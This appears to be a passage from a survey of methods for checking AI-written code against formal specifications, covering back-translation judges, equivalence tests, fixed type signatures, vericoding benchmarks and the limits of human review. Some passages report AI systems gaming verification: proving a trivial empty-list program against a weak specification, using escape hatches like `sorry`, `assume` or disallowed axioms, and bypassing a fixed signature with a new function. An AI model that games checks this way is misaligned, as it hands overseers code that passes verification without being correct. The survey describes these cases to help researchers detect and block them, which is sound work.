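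Monty judges faithfulness by back-translating each candidate and comparing the result with the original statement clause by clause. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of correct translations among those it returned from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another. But the simulated user in these tests always knew the right answer, so part of the gain came from outside the model.

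### When the code and specification are equivalent

A stricter comparison can detect a weak specification without a trusted test. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) requires that the code satisfy the specification and that the specification allow no output other than the code's. In the notation of the first section, every program in S must behave exactly like p.

They give the example of a method that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. Its specification says only that the result is at least a. If a is 3 and b is 5, the code returns 5, but the specification would also allow 3 or 100. Dafny therefore can't prove that the code's result is the only permitted one, so the pair of code and specification fails.

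The test needs no reference answer, but it can't detect a mistaken specification that fully describes a wrong program. It also rejects a specification that deliberately leaves a choice open, such as one that accepts any of several equally short routes.

Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which Grok-4 translates the specification back into natural language and Claude 4 judges whether the result matches the request. Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the three models they tested, solving 75.81% of Clover's problems within four attempts. It solved only 4.83% of newly generated problems that required harder algorithms.

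On those harder problems, Claude produced an equivalent program and specification in 10.34% of cases. More than half of these failed the second step, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to incorrect code. The sample is small, at most about thirty programs, and the second step can be wrong. In a separate test on filtered specifications, Claude approved only 83% of Grok-4's translations. But even if Claude had wrongly rejected 17% of good solutions, more than 40% of the equivalent pairs would still have been wrong.

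Failing the equivalence test is also limited evidence that a specification is faulty. Only 61.29% of the pairs in Clover's dataset passed, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that many of the specifications are incomplete. Some probably are, but a proof can fail for other reasons. In another dataset, they report as a fault that a method for swapping two array elements has no condition requiring the array's length to stay the same. The omission seems harmless, because a Dafny array can't change its length.

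### A translator that hasn't seen the request

The simplest way to compare a specification with a request is to give a model both and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that seeing the request biases how the model reads the specification. If the request is to sort a list, the model may overlook that the specification doesn't cover sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, divides the work between two model calls. A translator turns the specification into English without seeing the request, and a judge compares that English with the request without seeing the specification.

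One test case was `remove_front`, the contract from the first section that drops the last element instead of the first. The translator, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one". The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reported that this didn't match the request.

The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. Of these, 362 were Dafny contracts derived from Clover's programs, and the other 2,872 stated competition mathematics problems in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In 1,380 pairs the formal statement didn't match the requirement, including the 182 defective Dafny pairs, all of which pass verification. Among the faithful pairs, 1,029 had a formal statement that was reworded without changing its meaning, so a judge couldn't score well just by spotting edits.

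The comparison included two single-call baselines. In both, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the requirement and the formal statement together. The informed baseline also had a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches, which claimcheck's judge received too. The scores average the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs rejected:

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
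|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Informed single call | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck beat the informed baseline by 4.2 to 6.0 points, mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On Dafny, it also caught slightly more mismatches, 94.5% compared with 92.3%. On Lean it caught fewer, 88.4% compared with 95.9%, so someone mainly worried about missing a bad specification would have preferred the single-call baseline there.

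In a further experiment, the most direct test of withholding information, Amster and colleagues let the translator see the requirement and changed nothing else. The overall score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of mismatches caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. Presumably, seeing the requirement led the translator to describe what some contracts should have specified instead of what they did specify.

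Stronger judges benefited less from back-translation. Amster and colleagues tested this only with the version whose judge also sees the formal statement. The ranges cover the four languages:

| Judge | Informed single call | With back-translation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.3–80.3 | 77.9–83.8 | +1.0 to +27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7–84.0 | 82.0–87.6 | +3.6 to +13.1 |
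| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0–88.9 | 83.5–91.7 | +0.5 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92.2–95.6 | 92.8–96.1 | −0.4 to +0.9 |

Gemini did nearly as well when it read both texts at once, so a strong judge may not need the extra step. Hiding the formal statement from the judge helped Sonnet, but nobody has reported whether it would help Gemini.

The mismatches in this benchmark were also artificial. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of them simply negated the original statement, which is easy to notice. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study, Mathesis, that used Lean statements written by models and labelled by people. In that study, back-translation had a lower F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, than direct comparison (0.65 against 0.85). The study used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, throughout, but the errors in its statements were closer to the ones a generator would make.

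Direct judges can also reject correct statements. The judge in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample of Lean statements, and it rarely accepted an unfaithful one. But for two of the models whose statements it judged, only 4 of its 54 rejections were real translation errors. Zhang and colleagues explain that as models make fewer mistakes, false alarms make up a larger share of the rejections. An agent that revised every rejected statement from those two models would mostly be changing correct ones.

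### What withholding information can't supply

The benefit of withholding information doesn't depend on using different models. When Gemini acted as both translator and judge, the scores changed by at most 1.1 points. A generator can therefore improve its checks by limiting what each call reads, which stops mistakes from passing between texts through the prompt. But a fresh call to the same model has the same training, so it will tend to misread an ambiguous request the same way.

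The result also depends on which description the judge reads. Amster and colleagues left out the 60 examples in which Clover's researchers had weakened the docstring and contract together, because the two often still agree. Clover could reject those examples because the code was still correct. If a coding agent restates the request in a docstring and then checks its specification against that docstring, the check won't catch a misreading in the docstring. Comparing the specification with the user's own words avoids this problem.

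For the shop, even a comparison with the user's own request may miss the error. The shop stores its amounts in cents, but the generator's contract specifies that the customer's balance falls by `order.amount` euros. A translator that hasn't seen the request would describe this contract accurately, and the judge would then compare the description with "charge the customer for the order". Neither text mentions cents, so the judge might accept euros as the natural reading, or it might flag that the request doesn't give a unit. Flagging the unit would be useful here, but every specification adds details to a short request, and a judge that flagged all of them would reject almost everything. If the owner added to the request that amounts are stored in cents, the same translator and judge would probably find the error.

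## Do human-written interfaces and fixed type skeletons restore an independent check?

If a person writes the types or the specification, the generator's misreading no longer affects both the code and what it is checked against. The check is then independent, but only for the facts the person wrote down. In a test of translation from C to Rust with hand-written interfaces, the best model's code compiled for 69 of 100 projects after repair but passed the tests for only 28.

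### The owner declares cents

Suppose the owner of the shop writes the signature of `charge`, and the coding agent may not change it. The rest of the code is what the generator wrote before:

```python
Cents = NewType("Cents", int)                  # written by the owner

def charge(card: str, amount: Cents) -> str:   # written by the owner
    return bank.debit(card, euros=amount)

def settle(order: Order) -> str:
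    return charge(order.card, Euros(order.amount))   # error
```

The type checker now rejects the last line, because it passes `Euros` where the signature requires `Cents`. The line that sends the amount to the bank is also wrong, but the checker still accepts it because `bank.debit` takes a plain number and a `Cents` value counts as one.

The error shows that `charge` takes cents, but not that the shop stores its orders in cents. The generator can satisfy the checker in several ways, with very different results for an order of 1,250 cents:

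| Amount passed by `settle` | Amount passed by `charge` | The bank charges |
|---|---|---|
| `Cents(order.amount)` | `amount / 100` | 12.50 euros |
| `Cents(order.amount)` | `amount` | 1,250 euros |
| `Cents(order.amount * 100)` | `amount / 100` | 1,250 euros |
| `Cents(order.amount // 100)` | `amount / 100` | 0.12 euros |

The third row is probably the most dangerous. A generator that still treats order amounts as euros would convert the amount to cents in `settle` and back to euros in `charge`. Both conversions would look careful, but the customer would pay a hundred times too much.

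The owner can prevent most of this by declaring the unit where the number enters the program, with `amount: Cents` in the definition of `Order`. `settle` can then pass `order.amount` to `charge` without converting it. The checker would still accept a multiplication by 100, since the product is a plain whole number that the generator can label as `Cents` again. But a generator that has read the definition has no reason to multiply. Here the owner's type helps more by giving the generator the unit than by letting the checker catch a mistake.

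At the other end, the owner could declare that the bank function takes `Euros` and write the only function that converts `Cents` to `Euros`. Passing an unconverted amount would then be an error. The generator could still relabel the amount with `Euros(amount)`, so the project would also need a rule against creating `Euros` outside the conversion function.

### What stays fixed in each arrangement

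A person can write a few signatures, as the owner did. A type skeleton instead fixes the type definitions and signatures of a whole program, often carried over from an existing one, and the generator fills in the function bodies. A person can also write a full specification. These arrangements leave different decisions to the generator:

| | The generator may not change | The generator still decides | Errors that become visible |
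|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures written by a person | The stated types of the chosen functions | Function bodies, helper functions and their types | Code that mixes up things the person gave different types |
| Skeleton from an existing program | All type definitions and function signatures | Function bodies | Missing functions, and values that don't fit the old program's types |
| Full specification written by a person | Signatures, preconditions and postconditions | The algorithm, its speed, and any output the specification leaves open | Any output the specification forbids |

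A skeleton is independent of the generator, but it contains only what the old program's developers expressed in types. If the shop's old program declared `amount: int`, the skeleton will too, without specifying cents.

### Skeletons in code translation

Any type-correct function bodies will fit a skeleton, even if they do nothing useful. *Skeleton-Guided-Translation* (2025) makes its skeletons by replacing each function body with a trivial one, such as `return 0` or `return null`, so that the program still compiles. The skeletons also took considerable manual work, because most no longer compiled after translation into the new language.

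*Program Skeletons for Automated Program Translation* (2025) translates Python into JavaScript. It uses fixed rules to carry over the function signatures and the nesting of the code, and a model fills in the gaps. JavaScript signatures contain no types, so this skeleton mainly determines the program's structure. The method therefore also specifies what each piece of code must do. For example, starting from a given state, a piece must first call the function `unpack_binary` with particular arguments and later return a particular value.

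The C-to-Rust test is *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Four of the researchers wrote Rust type definitions and function signatures for 100 C projects, 3,085 functions in all, and left the function bodies empty. They implemented 20 of the projects to check that the interfaces were usable. Models then received the C code, the Rust interface and the tests, and had to write the bodies. A translation succeeded if it kept to the interface, compiled and passed every test.

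The results below give the number of projects that compiled, followed by the number that passed the tests:

| | First attempt | After three repairs using compiler errors | After three repairs using compiler errors and failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 32 / 15 | 69 / 28 | 54 / 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 / 13 | 54 / 23 | 49 / 32 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 7 | 52 / 18 | 42 / 22 |

The compiler found many real mistakes. On the first attempt, 30% of o1's projects had mismatched types and 42% broke Rust's rules about which code may use or change a value. After repair, those shares fell to 8% and 9%. Repairs based on compiler errors made 37 more of o1's projects compile, but only 13 more passed their tests. Some of the failures occurred because a model had left functions unfinished, which the compiler allows if the body is a placeholder. o1 left placeholders in only 11% of projects after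 repair, so they probably explain a minority of its failures.

These models are well over a year old, and current ones would surely pass more tests. Every model received the interface, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the interface helped.

### Filling a typed hole

A typed hole is a gap in a program for which the language's tools can work out the required type. *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (2024) describes an assistant for Hazel, a programming language built around such gaps. When a programmer types `??`, the assistant sends a model the expected type, the definitions of all the types used in it, and the headers of related functions. It then checks the model's code and sends any errors back to the model, at most twice.

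In the paper's main example, the model has to write the update function for a small painting program, which takes the program's current state and a user action and returns the new state. Given only the function's header and a one-line comment, GPT-4 typically invented plausible but wrong names for the actions. In an example with the definitions included, it used the real ones, such as `SelectEmoji` and `StampEmoji`. The checker would have rejected an invented name, but the definitions let the model avoid the error.

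The types still don't catch every mistake. `StampEmoji` contains a row and a column, but `Row` and `Col` are both aliases for whole numbers, so a model could swap them and the program would pass the checker but paint the wrong cell. The researchers test behaviour separately, with 10 to 15 tests for each of five small programs. They compare eight versions of the assistant, with and without the type definitions, related headers and error correction.

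### Code and proof from a given specification

A full specification can rule out the swapped row and column. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do at vericoding, in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, of which 10,868 passed its quality checks. On most tasks, models had five attempts, and they saw the verifier's errors after each one.

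| | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The paper's headline rates are those in the last column, which no single model reached.

People wrote some of the specifications, but models translated many of them from another formal language or from ordinary documentation. Another model compared the translations with the originals, and the researchers inspected a random sample. The benchmark therefore only partly tests working from human-written specifications.

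Bursuc and colleagues also inspected five successful solutions for each language and source, roughly 120 programs in total. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So for roughly a quarter of the programs inspected, the proof was valid but the specification didn't match the intended meaning of its source.

In one case, the task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order and, for every number x, required that

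x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the result)

A model wrote code that returns an empty list for every input and proved it correct. The proof works because an empty result makes both sides of the specification's condition false for every x, so the condition holds. The file also included an example input with its expected output, and the code would have failed that example. Another specification, for the convolution of two lists of numbers, constrained only the length of the result.

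Weak specifications can also raise the success rate. Bursuc and colleagues reported one set of Lean tasks separately because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of that set, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

For one group of tasks, the researchers added a plain-language description to the prompt, but this didn't significantly improve the success rate. That is unsurprising, because the verifier checks programs only against the specification. A description might still lead a model to write a more sensible program where the specification is weak, but the success rate wouldn't measure that.

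Models have since become much better at this. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) used 423 of the Lean specifications. It excluded groups that models had derived from documentation or Python code, and groups that came partly from GitHub scrapes. In roughly the original setup, without reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. As an agent that could reason, search Lean's mathematics library and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with fifty. For Dafny, *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro on an easier task, where the program already exists and the model only adds the hints the verifier needs. Because proofs are now this easy to obtain, the quality of the specification matters more.

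### Specifications that allow only one answer

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language that rejects weak specifications before anyone runs the program. The programmer writes only a specification, and a model writes the code and the proofs. To specify a function that finds the largest number in a list, for example, the programmer states that the list must not be empty, that the result is one of its elements, and that no element is larger.

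A conventional program translates the specification into Dafny. The model must then prove that the specification is unambiguous. In slightly simplified notation, if pre(x) means that x is a permitted input and q(x, o) means that the specification allows output o for it, the condition is

if pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂.

Djinnlang also requires the model to prove that the specification allows some output for every permitted input, and that its code satisfies the specification. The first proof serves a similar purpose to the equivalence test by Zeng and colleagues in the previous section, but it concerns only the specification, whereas their test compared a specification with a particular program.

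This condition would have caught both weak specifications from the vericoding benchmark. For the list containing only 1, the faulty duplicate-removal specification allows either an empty list or the list itself. The convolution specification allows any numbers, as long as there are enough of them.

The existence proof catches contradictions, so Henniger and colleagues advise programmers to state the same thing in several ways. Their example is a function that turns a number into text. One line calculates each digit as a remainder after division by 10, and a second, redundant line requires every character to be at most "9". If the programmer types 100 instead of 10, the two lines conflict for a number such as 12, and the proof fails.

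Henniger and colleagues tested Djinnlang on a Sudoku solver, a compression program and an interpreter for a small language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all 256 required proofs. GPT-6 Astra also completed another 2,106 proofs for Djinnlang's own translator, which is specified in 4,088 lines. Failed proofs revealed four mistakes in drafts of the translator's specification.

The specifications fixed the programs' outputs but not their speed or memory use. After a round of optimisation, Claude's solver took 0.13 seconds on the hardest Sudoku puzzles and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds. The first version of GPT-6 Astra's compression program crashed on all three large test files because it ran out of stack space, even though its proofs were valid.

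The cents-and-euros mistake would still pass, because "the bank charges `order.amount` euros" allows exactly one charge for each order.

### Keeping the statement fixed

A human-written specification is no use as a check if the generator can edit it. The vericoding benchmark prevents this by giving the model a file with marked gaps and accepting only text for those gaps. In Yao's version, the software inserts each new attempt into the original file, so earlier attempts can't have altered the specification.

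The text a model inserts in a gap can still weaken the check. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a proof, and Dafny's `assume` makes the verifier take a statement as true. The benchmark searches the model's text for these and similar features. Bursuc and colleagues also worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, commenting out the specification in between, but they didn't see this happen.

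Djinnlang lets the agent work on a whole file and then compares the file with the specification. The final check translates the specification again, in case the agent has changed the earlier translation. It then searches for escape hatches and requires every signature and contract to appear in the file word for word, so that only the bodies may differ.

A benchmark's results depend on how strictly it enforces such rules. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent using Fable 5 solved all 100 Lean tasks under the benchmark's rules. The count fell to 89 when solutions could not use disallowed axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A separate proof checker accepted 62 of the 70 solutions listed for it. With Opus 5 at a higher effort setting, the agent solved 96 tasks under the axiom restriction,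 and the separate checker accepted all 69 listed solutions.

In an ordinary project, the owner could keep `Cents`, `Order` and the signature of `charge` in a file that the agent can't edit, and have the build compare the final signatures with the originals. The agent could still write a second function, `charge_order`, with its own types, and call that instead. To prevent this, the owner would have to make `charge` the only function that can access the bank.

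A tool can also enforce the types while the model writes, as the type-constrained method for TypeScript does. With the owner's signature fixed, such a tool would block `Euros(order.amount)` as an argument to `charge`. But if the model then wrote `Cents(order.amount * 100)`, nobody would see the type error that was the only sign that the model and the owner had used different units. Recording blocked attempts would preserve that sign.

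### Whose knowledge is in the statement?

People make mistakes in interfaces too. *&inator* (2026), which presents a tool for translating C interfaces into Rust, compared the tool's results with the hand-written interfaces in CRUST-Bench. They were largely the same, but the hand-written interface for a function that pads text left out a parameter, `dest_sz`, which is presumably the size of the output buffer. Another hand-written interface used the same general type for every parameter that pointed to a node in a tree, which *&inator* describes as imprecise. Generated code can match these interfaces exactly and still differ from the C program.

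Protecting a signature also doesn't help if the agent proposed it and the owner approved it without checking the unit. A model wrote the three test specifications for Djinnlang, though Henniger and colleagues say they checked them carefully. That review may well have been enough for Sudoku, whose rules anyone can look up, but a reviewer of the shop's specification would need to know how the shop stores its amounts.

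The owner's advantage is knowledge that the generator lacks, but owners don't always have it. An owner who has only seen prices on the website, where they appear in euros, might declare `Euros` too. In that case it would be better to take the type from the shop's data manual or the program that writes the orders.

It is still unclear how many misreadings a person's types would expose. CRUST-Bench, the vericoding benchmark and the Djinnlang tests gave every model the outside statement, so none of them compares it with types the model wrote itself. A direct test would give a model the same ambiguous requests twice, once with a person's type signatures and once without. It would count the wrong programs the checker rejects separately from those the model avoids writing because it has read the person's types.

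## How much work do writing and reviewing specifications leave to people?

When a model writes the specification as well as the code, somebody who knows the requirement still has to decide whether the specification is right. Programmers find this hard. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged model-written postconditions. They recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and each judgement took nearly two minutes. Models can now write many of the proofs, so judgements like these will probably be much of the work left to people.

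### Misreading a short formula

Linear temporal logic is a language for specifying how a system may change over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers who knew the language to translate short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas. The shares of wrong answers were:

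| | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many readers misunderstood "until". For a panel of coloured lights, the formula "red until green" requires the green light to come on at some point. Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 gave at least one answer that would let the panel stay red forever.

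When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". A formula without it applies only to the first moment, so "the door is closed" is a weak specification, and a verifier would accept a program that opens the door a second later.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people a task closer to a review. Participants read specifications, written in a related logic, for robots playing capture the flag. They had to decide whether each specification was valid, meaning that every permitted plan would win the game, whether some permitted plan could lose it, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

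The participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were also particularly prone to overconfidence. MIT News quotes Siu as saying the rules were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". He also acknowledges that even specialists don't train for this kind of checking.

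### Judging a model's postconditions

Kaufman and Murali's experiment is closer to working with a coding agent. Each participant saw ten short Python functions, each with a description and a postcondition that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one right answer.

One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, in order and without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition builds the expected answer from the first list but doesn't remove repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it requires [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the people who saw this postcondition noticed a problem, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

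The correct version is weak, though. It requires only that every returned element be in both lists and that the result be in order without repeats, so an empty list always satisfies it. Kaufman and Murali count it as correct because it never rejects a right answer. Programmers' accuracy on such postconditions doesn't show whether they notice what is missing. Their separate ratings of completeness correlated only weakly (rank correlation 0.18) with how many artificial bugs a postcondition could detect.

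The participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and programming experience made no measurable difference. They took 123 seconds on average to spot an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one.

At these rates, approval doesn't say much. Suppose 80% of a model's postconditions are correct before review. The reviewer accepts 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, so the share of accepted postconditions that are correct is

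0.80 × 0.74 / (0.80 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.51) ≈ 85%

The review raises the share from 80% to 85%, and the reviewer has also rejected a quarter of the good ones.

These figures may not apply to a user reviewing an agent's specification. The models were old and the functions were tiny. Participants were also told to assume that the code was correct, which a user can't do. That probably made the task easier than a real review, because participants could compare the postcondition with working code.

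Kaufman and Murali also asked ten programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for five of the functions. The programmers got 39 of 50 right, a better rate than in the main experiment, perhaps because talking made them more careful. Seven of their 11 mistakes were in answers based at least partly on intuition. They did best when they could match each clause of the postcondition to a phrase in the description, which suggests that a specification is easier to review if each clause covers one requirement.

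Comparable measurements for Lean don't seem to exist. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment comparing how well people and models read the same five specifications in Lean and in another formal language, with ordinary mathematical notation as a baseline.

### Errors that experts left in

Experts also make mistakes in specifications they write themselves. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers.

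Faria (2017), in the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes a paper that found bugs in the specifications, auxiliary tools, and shim layer of these systems. The shim layer is the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and operating system. More than eight months of searching turned up no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

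The paper contrasts this with the known bugs in unverified systems. Jones (2017), replying under the same title, objects that it would be more useful to compare proofs with other ways of spending the same resources. That is a fair objection to the claim that proofs are worth the resources they require, but it doesn't affect the finding about where the bugs were.

*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of a specification that may or may not require the system to carry out a request at most once. If a payment system's specification omitted this requirement, a program that charged a customer twice could still pass verification.

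Small specifications have errors too. Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 18% of the expert-written specifications in DafnySynthesis, a benchmark of simple programs, in addition to the 10% that Clover's researchers had already judged wrong. Zeng and colleagues apply a strict standard, so some of the problems they found may be harmless.

Trying to prove a specification's properties sometimes exposes a mistake in it. *BesFS* (2018) describes a file system with a machine-checked safety proof. Its specification originally required the current position in a file to be less than the file's length. This excluded every new file, because a new file has length 0 and its only valid position is also 0. The developers noticed the error only when they couldn't prove certain statements.

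Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reporting on a research seminar, write that researchers understand little about what makes a specification correct or how to check that it reflects a user's intent.

### What is left to read

Proofs can be much longer than the code they verify. One example is a verified version of Raft, a protocol that keeps several machines in agreement. It was built with Verdi, one of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the implementation has about 1,000 lines, while one part of the proof has 5,000 and another has 30,000.

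A machine checks the proof, so a person only has to read the statement being proved and any definitions it uses. In Zeng and colleagues' Dafny versions of problems from the programming site LeetCode, the average program has 1.7 postconditions and 5.1 loop invariants. For a set of newly composed problems, the averages are 3.1 and 7.3. A loop invariant is a statement that remains true each time a loop repeats, and the verifier needs it for the proof. If an invariant is wrong, the proof fails, so the user doesn't have to check it.

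Zeng and colleagues say those postconditions are incomplete, so faithful ones would be longer. Still, for a small, well-defined task, a person needs to approve only a few lines.

Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a full formal specification of a messy, real-world application is often much harder and longer to write than the application itself. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is plausible. Djinnlang's translator, from the previous section, needed 4,088 lines of specification.

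The essay's sample test for a sorting function has the same gap as the earlier Dafny example. It checks only that the result is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

Few studies have measured how long people take to write specifications. Students in Greenman and colleagues' 2021 survey took a median of 93 minutes to answer 19 questions, ten of which were translations of single sentences about three lights. That time includes periods when they weren't working.

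### When output doubles

Reviewing specifications would compete for time with code review, which already gets too little time in some companies. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

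The company reached the goal after ten months. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
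| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests grew so much, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People commented on more pull requests than before, but the median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and bug fixes were not unusually common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may see smaller changes.

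*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds a similar lack of review in open-source projects, where most pull requests written by a person together with an AI tool closed without an explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, it may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

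A short specification could reduce people's work if they read it instead of the code, but it adds work if they have to read both.

### Reading signatures or reading postconditions

Suppose a program generated for a shop passes the type checker but contains 20 errors, all due to the generator's misunderstandings. Six are visible in the type signatures, for example because a signature declares `Euros` where the shop uses cents. The user spends 10 minutes reading the 40 signatures, 15 seconds on each, and notices four of the six errors. Once the user corrects those four signatures, the checker reports the code that conflicts with them. Sixteen errors remain, two that the user missed and 14 that no signature shows.

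Suppose the generator has also written 60 postconditions, and the user reads those instead. Fifteen of the errors are visible, each in a different postcondition. At the rates in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, the user would notice about seven of these 15 errors and object to about 12 of the 45 correct postconditions.

| Hypothetical review of 20 errors | 40 signatures | 60 postconditions |
|---|---|---|
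| Errors visible | 6 | 15 |
| Errors the user notices | 4 | 7 |
| Errors that remain | 16 | 13 |
| Reading time | 10 minutes | about 1¾ hours |

The fuller specification exposes more than twice as many errors, but the user finds only three more and spends about ten times as long reading. More than half of the user's objections would be mistaken. If the user acts on one by changing a correct postcondition to a wrong one, the verifier will often reject the correct code and reveal the mistake, which limits the harm.

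Extra postconditions would help less than better reading. If the postconditions covered all 20 errors and the user still noticed half of those covered, the user would notice about ten. If they still covered only 15 but the user noticed three quarters of those, the user would notice about 11, without having more to read.

The calculation is probably too favorable to the postconditions in one respect. The 49% comes from postconditions that reject right answers, and a missing clause may be harder to notice.

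### Asking about examples

A tool could show the shop owner a question instead of a formula, such as "The stored amount of an order is 1,250. How much should the customer pay?" The owner would answer 12.50 euros, which would clearly conflict with the 1,250 required by the generator's specification. The programmers who thought aloud also used examples. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, they had worked through an input on which it failed.

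The choice of example determines whether a user can notice a misreading. For the request to remove duplicates, the list 1, 2, 3 gives the same result under both readings, while 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 gives different results. Monty, the tool for Java assertions described earlier, looks for a case on which two candidate translations differ and asks the user which result is right. But if every candidate assumes euros, no case will produce a difference over currency. A tool should therefore also have the user check a few ordinary cases on which all its candidates agree.

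A computer can check a specification against an example only if it can evaluate the specification. A postcondition that refers to every whole number may be fine for a proof, but a program can't test it by trying them all. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write each postcondition in Lean twice, in one form suited to describing the result and another that Lean can run on test cases. Lean could prove the two forms equivalent for 99.2% of the accepted outputs. When they are equivalent, an example that satisfies the second form also satisfies the first, which is the one the verifier uses.

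Examples can also guide people who are new to formal methods. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students with six weeks of Dafny experience wrote missing specifications for short programs. With an AI tool, they succeeded on 18 of 21 tasks (85.7%). The programs came with tests that would pass only if the specification was right, so the students didn't have to judge it on their own. Outside a course, someone who knows the requirement would have to supply those tests.

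### A language the user can confirm

Councilman and colleagues designed a formal query language for their tool Astrogator. The query language reads much like ordinary English and covers tasks in Ansible, the language for configuring remote machines. The user confirms that the query matches the request, and Astrogator then checks the generated code against the query.

The query uses the same concepts as the request, so the user doesn't need to know how the code works. In one task, a program had to set a variable in a settings file by replacing that variable's line. The correct code searches for lines that begin with `key=`, but some models searched for lines that begin with `key`, which could also overwrite the line for a variable called `keys`. A user would need to read the search pattern closely to notice this, but the query only has to state which variable to set.

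On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures measure the verifier's accuracy, not how often a user would approve a wrong query.

A narrow language may also help people because its designers can require details that users tend to forget. If a query language for payments required a unit with every amount, the generator would have to write "1,250 euros" or "1,250 cents", and the owner would see the unit. But somebody has to design such a language for each field, and the designers can only require the details they know to be important.

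### Explaining the specification in English

A model can also translate the specification into English for the user. Zeng and colleagues propose this as the last step before a user accepts a program, but their tests, like the experiments on claimcheck, used a model as the judge. The evidence on human readers is discouraging.

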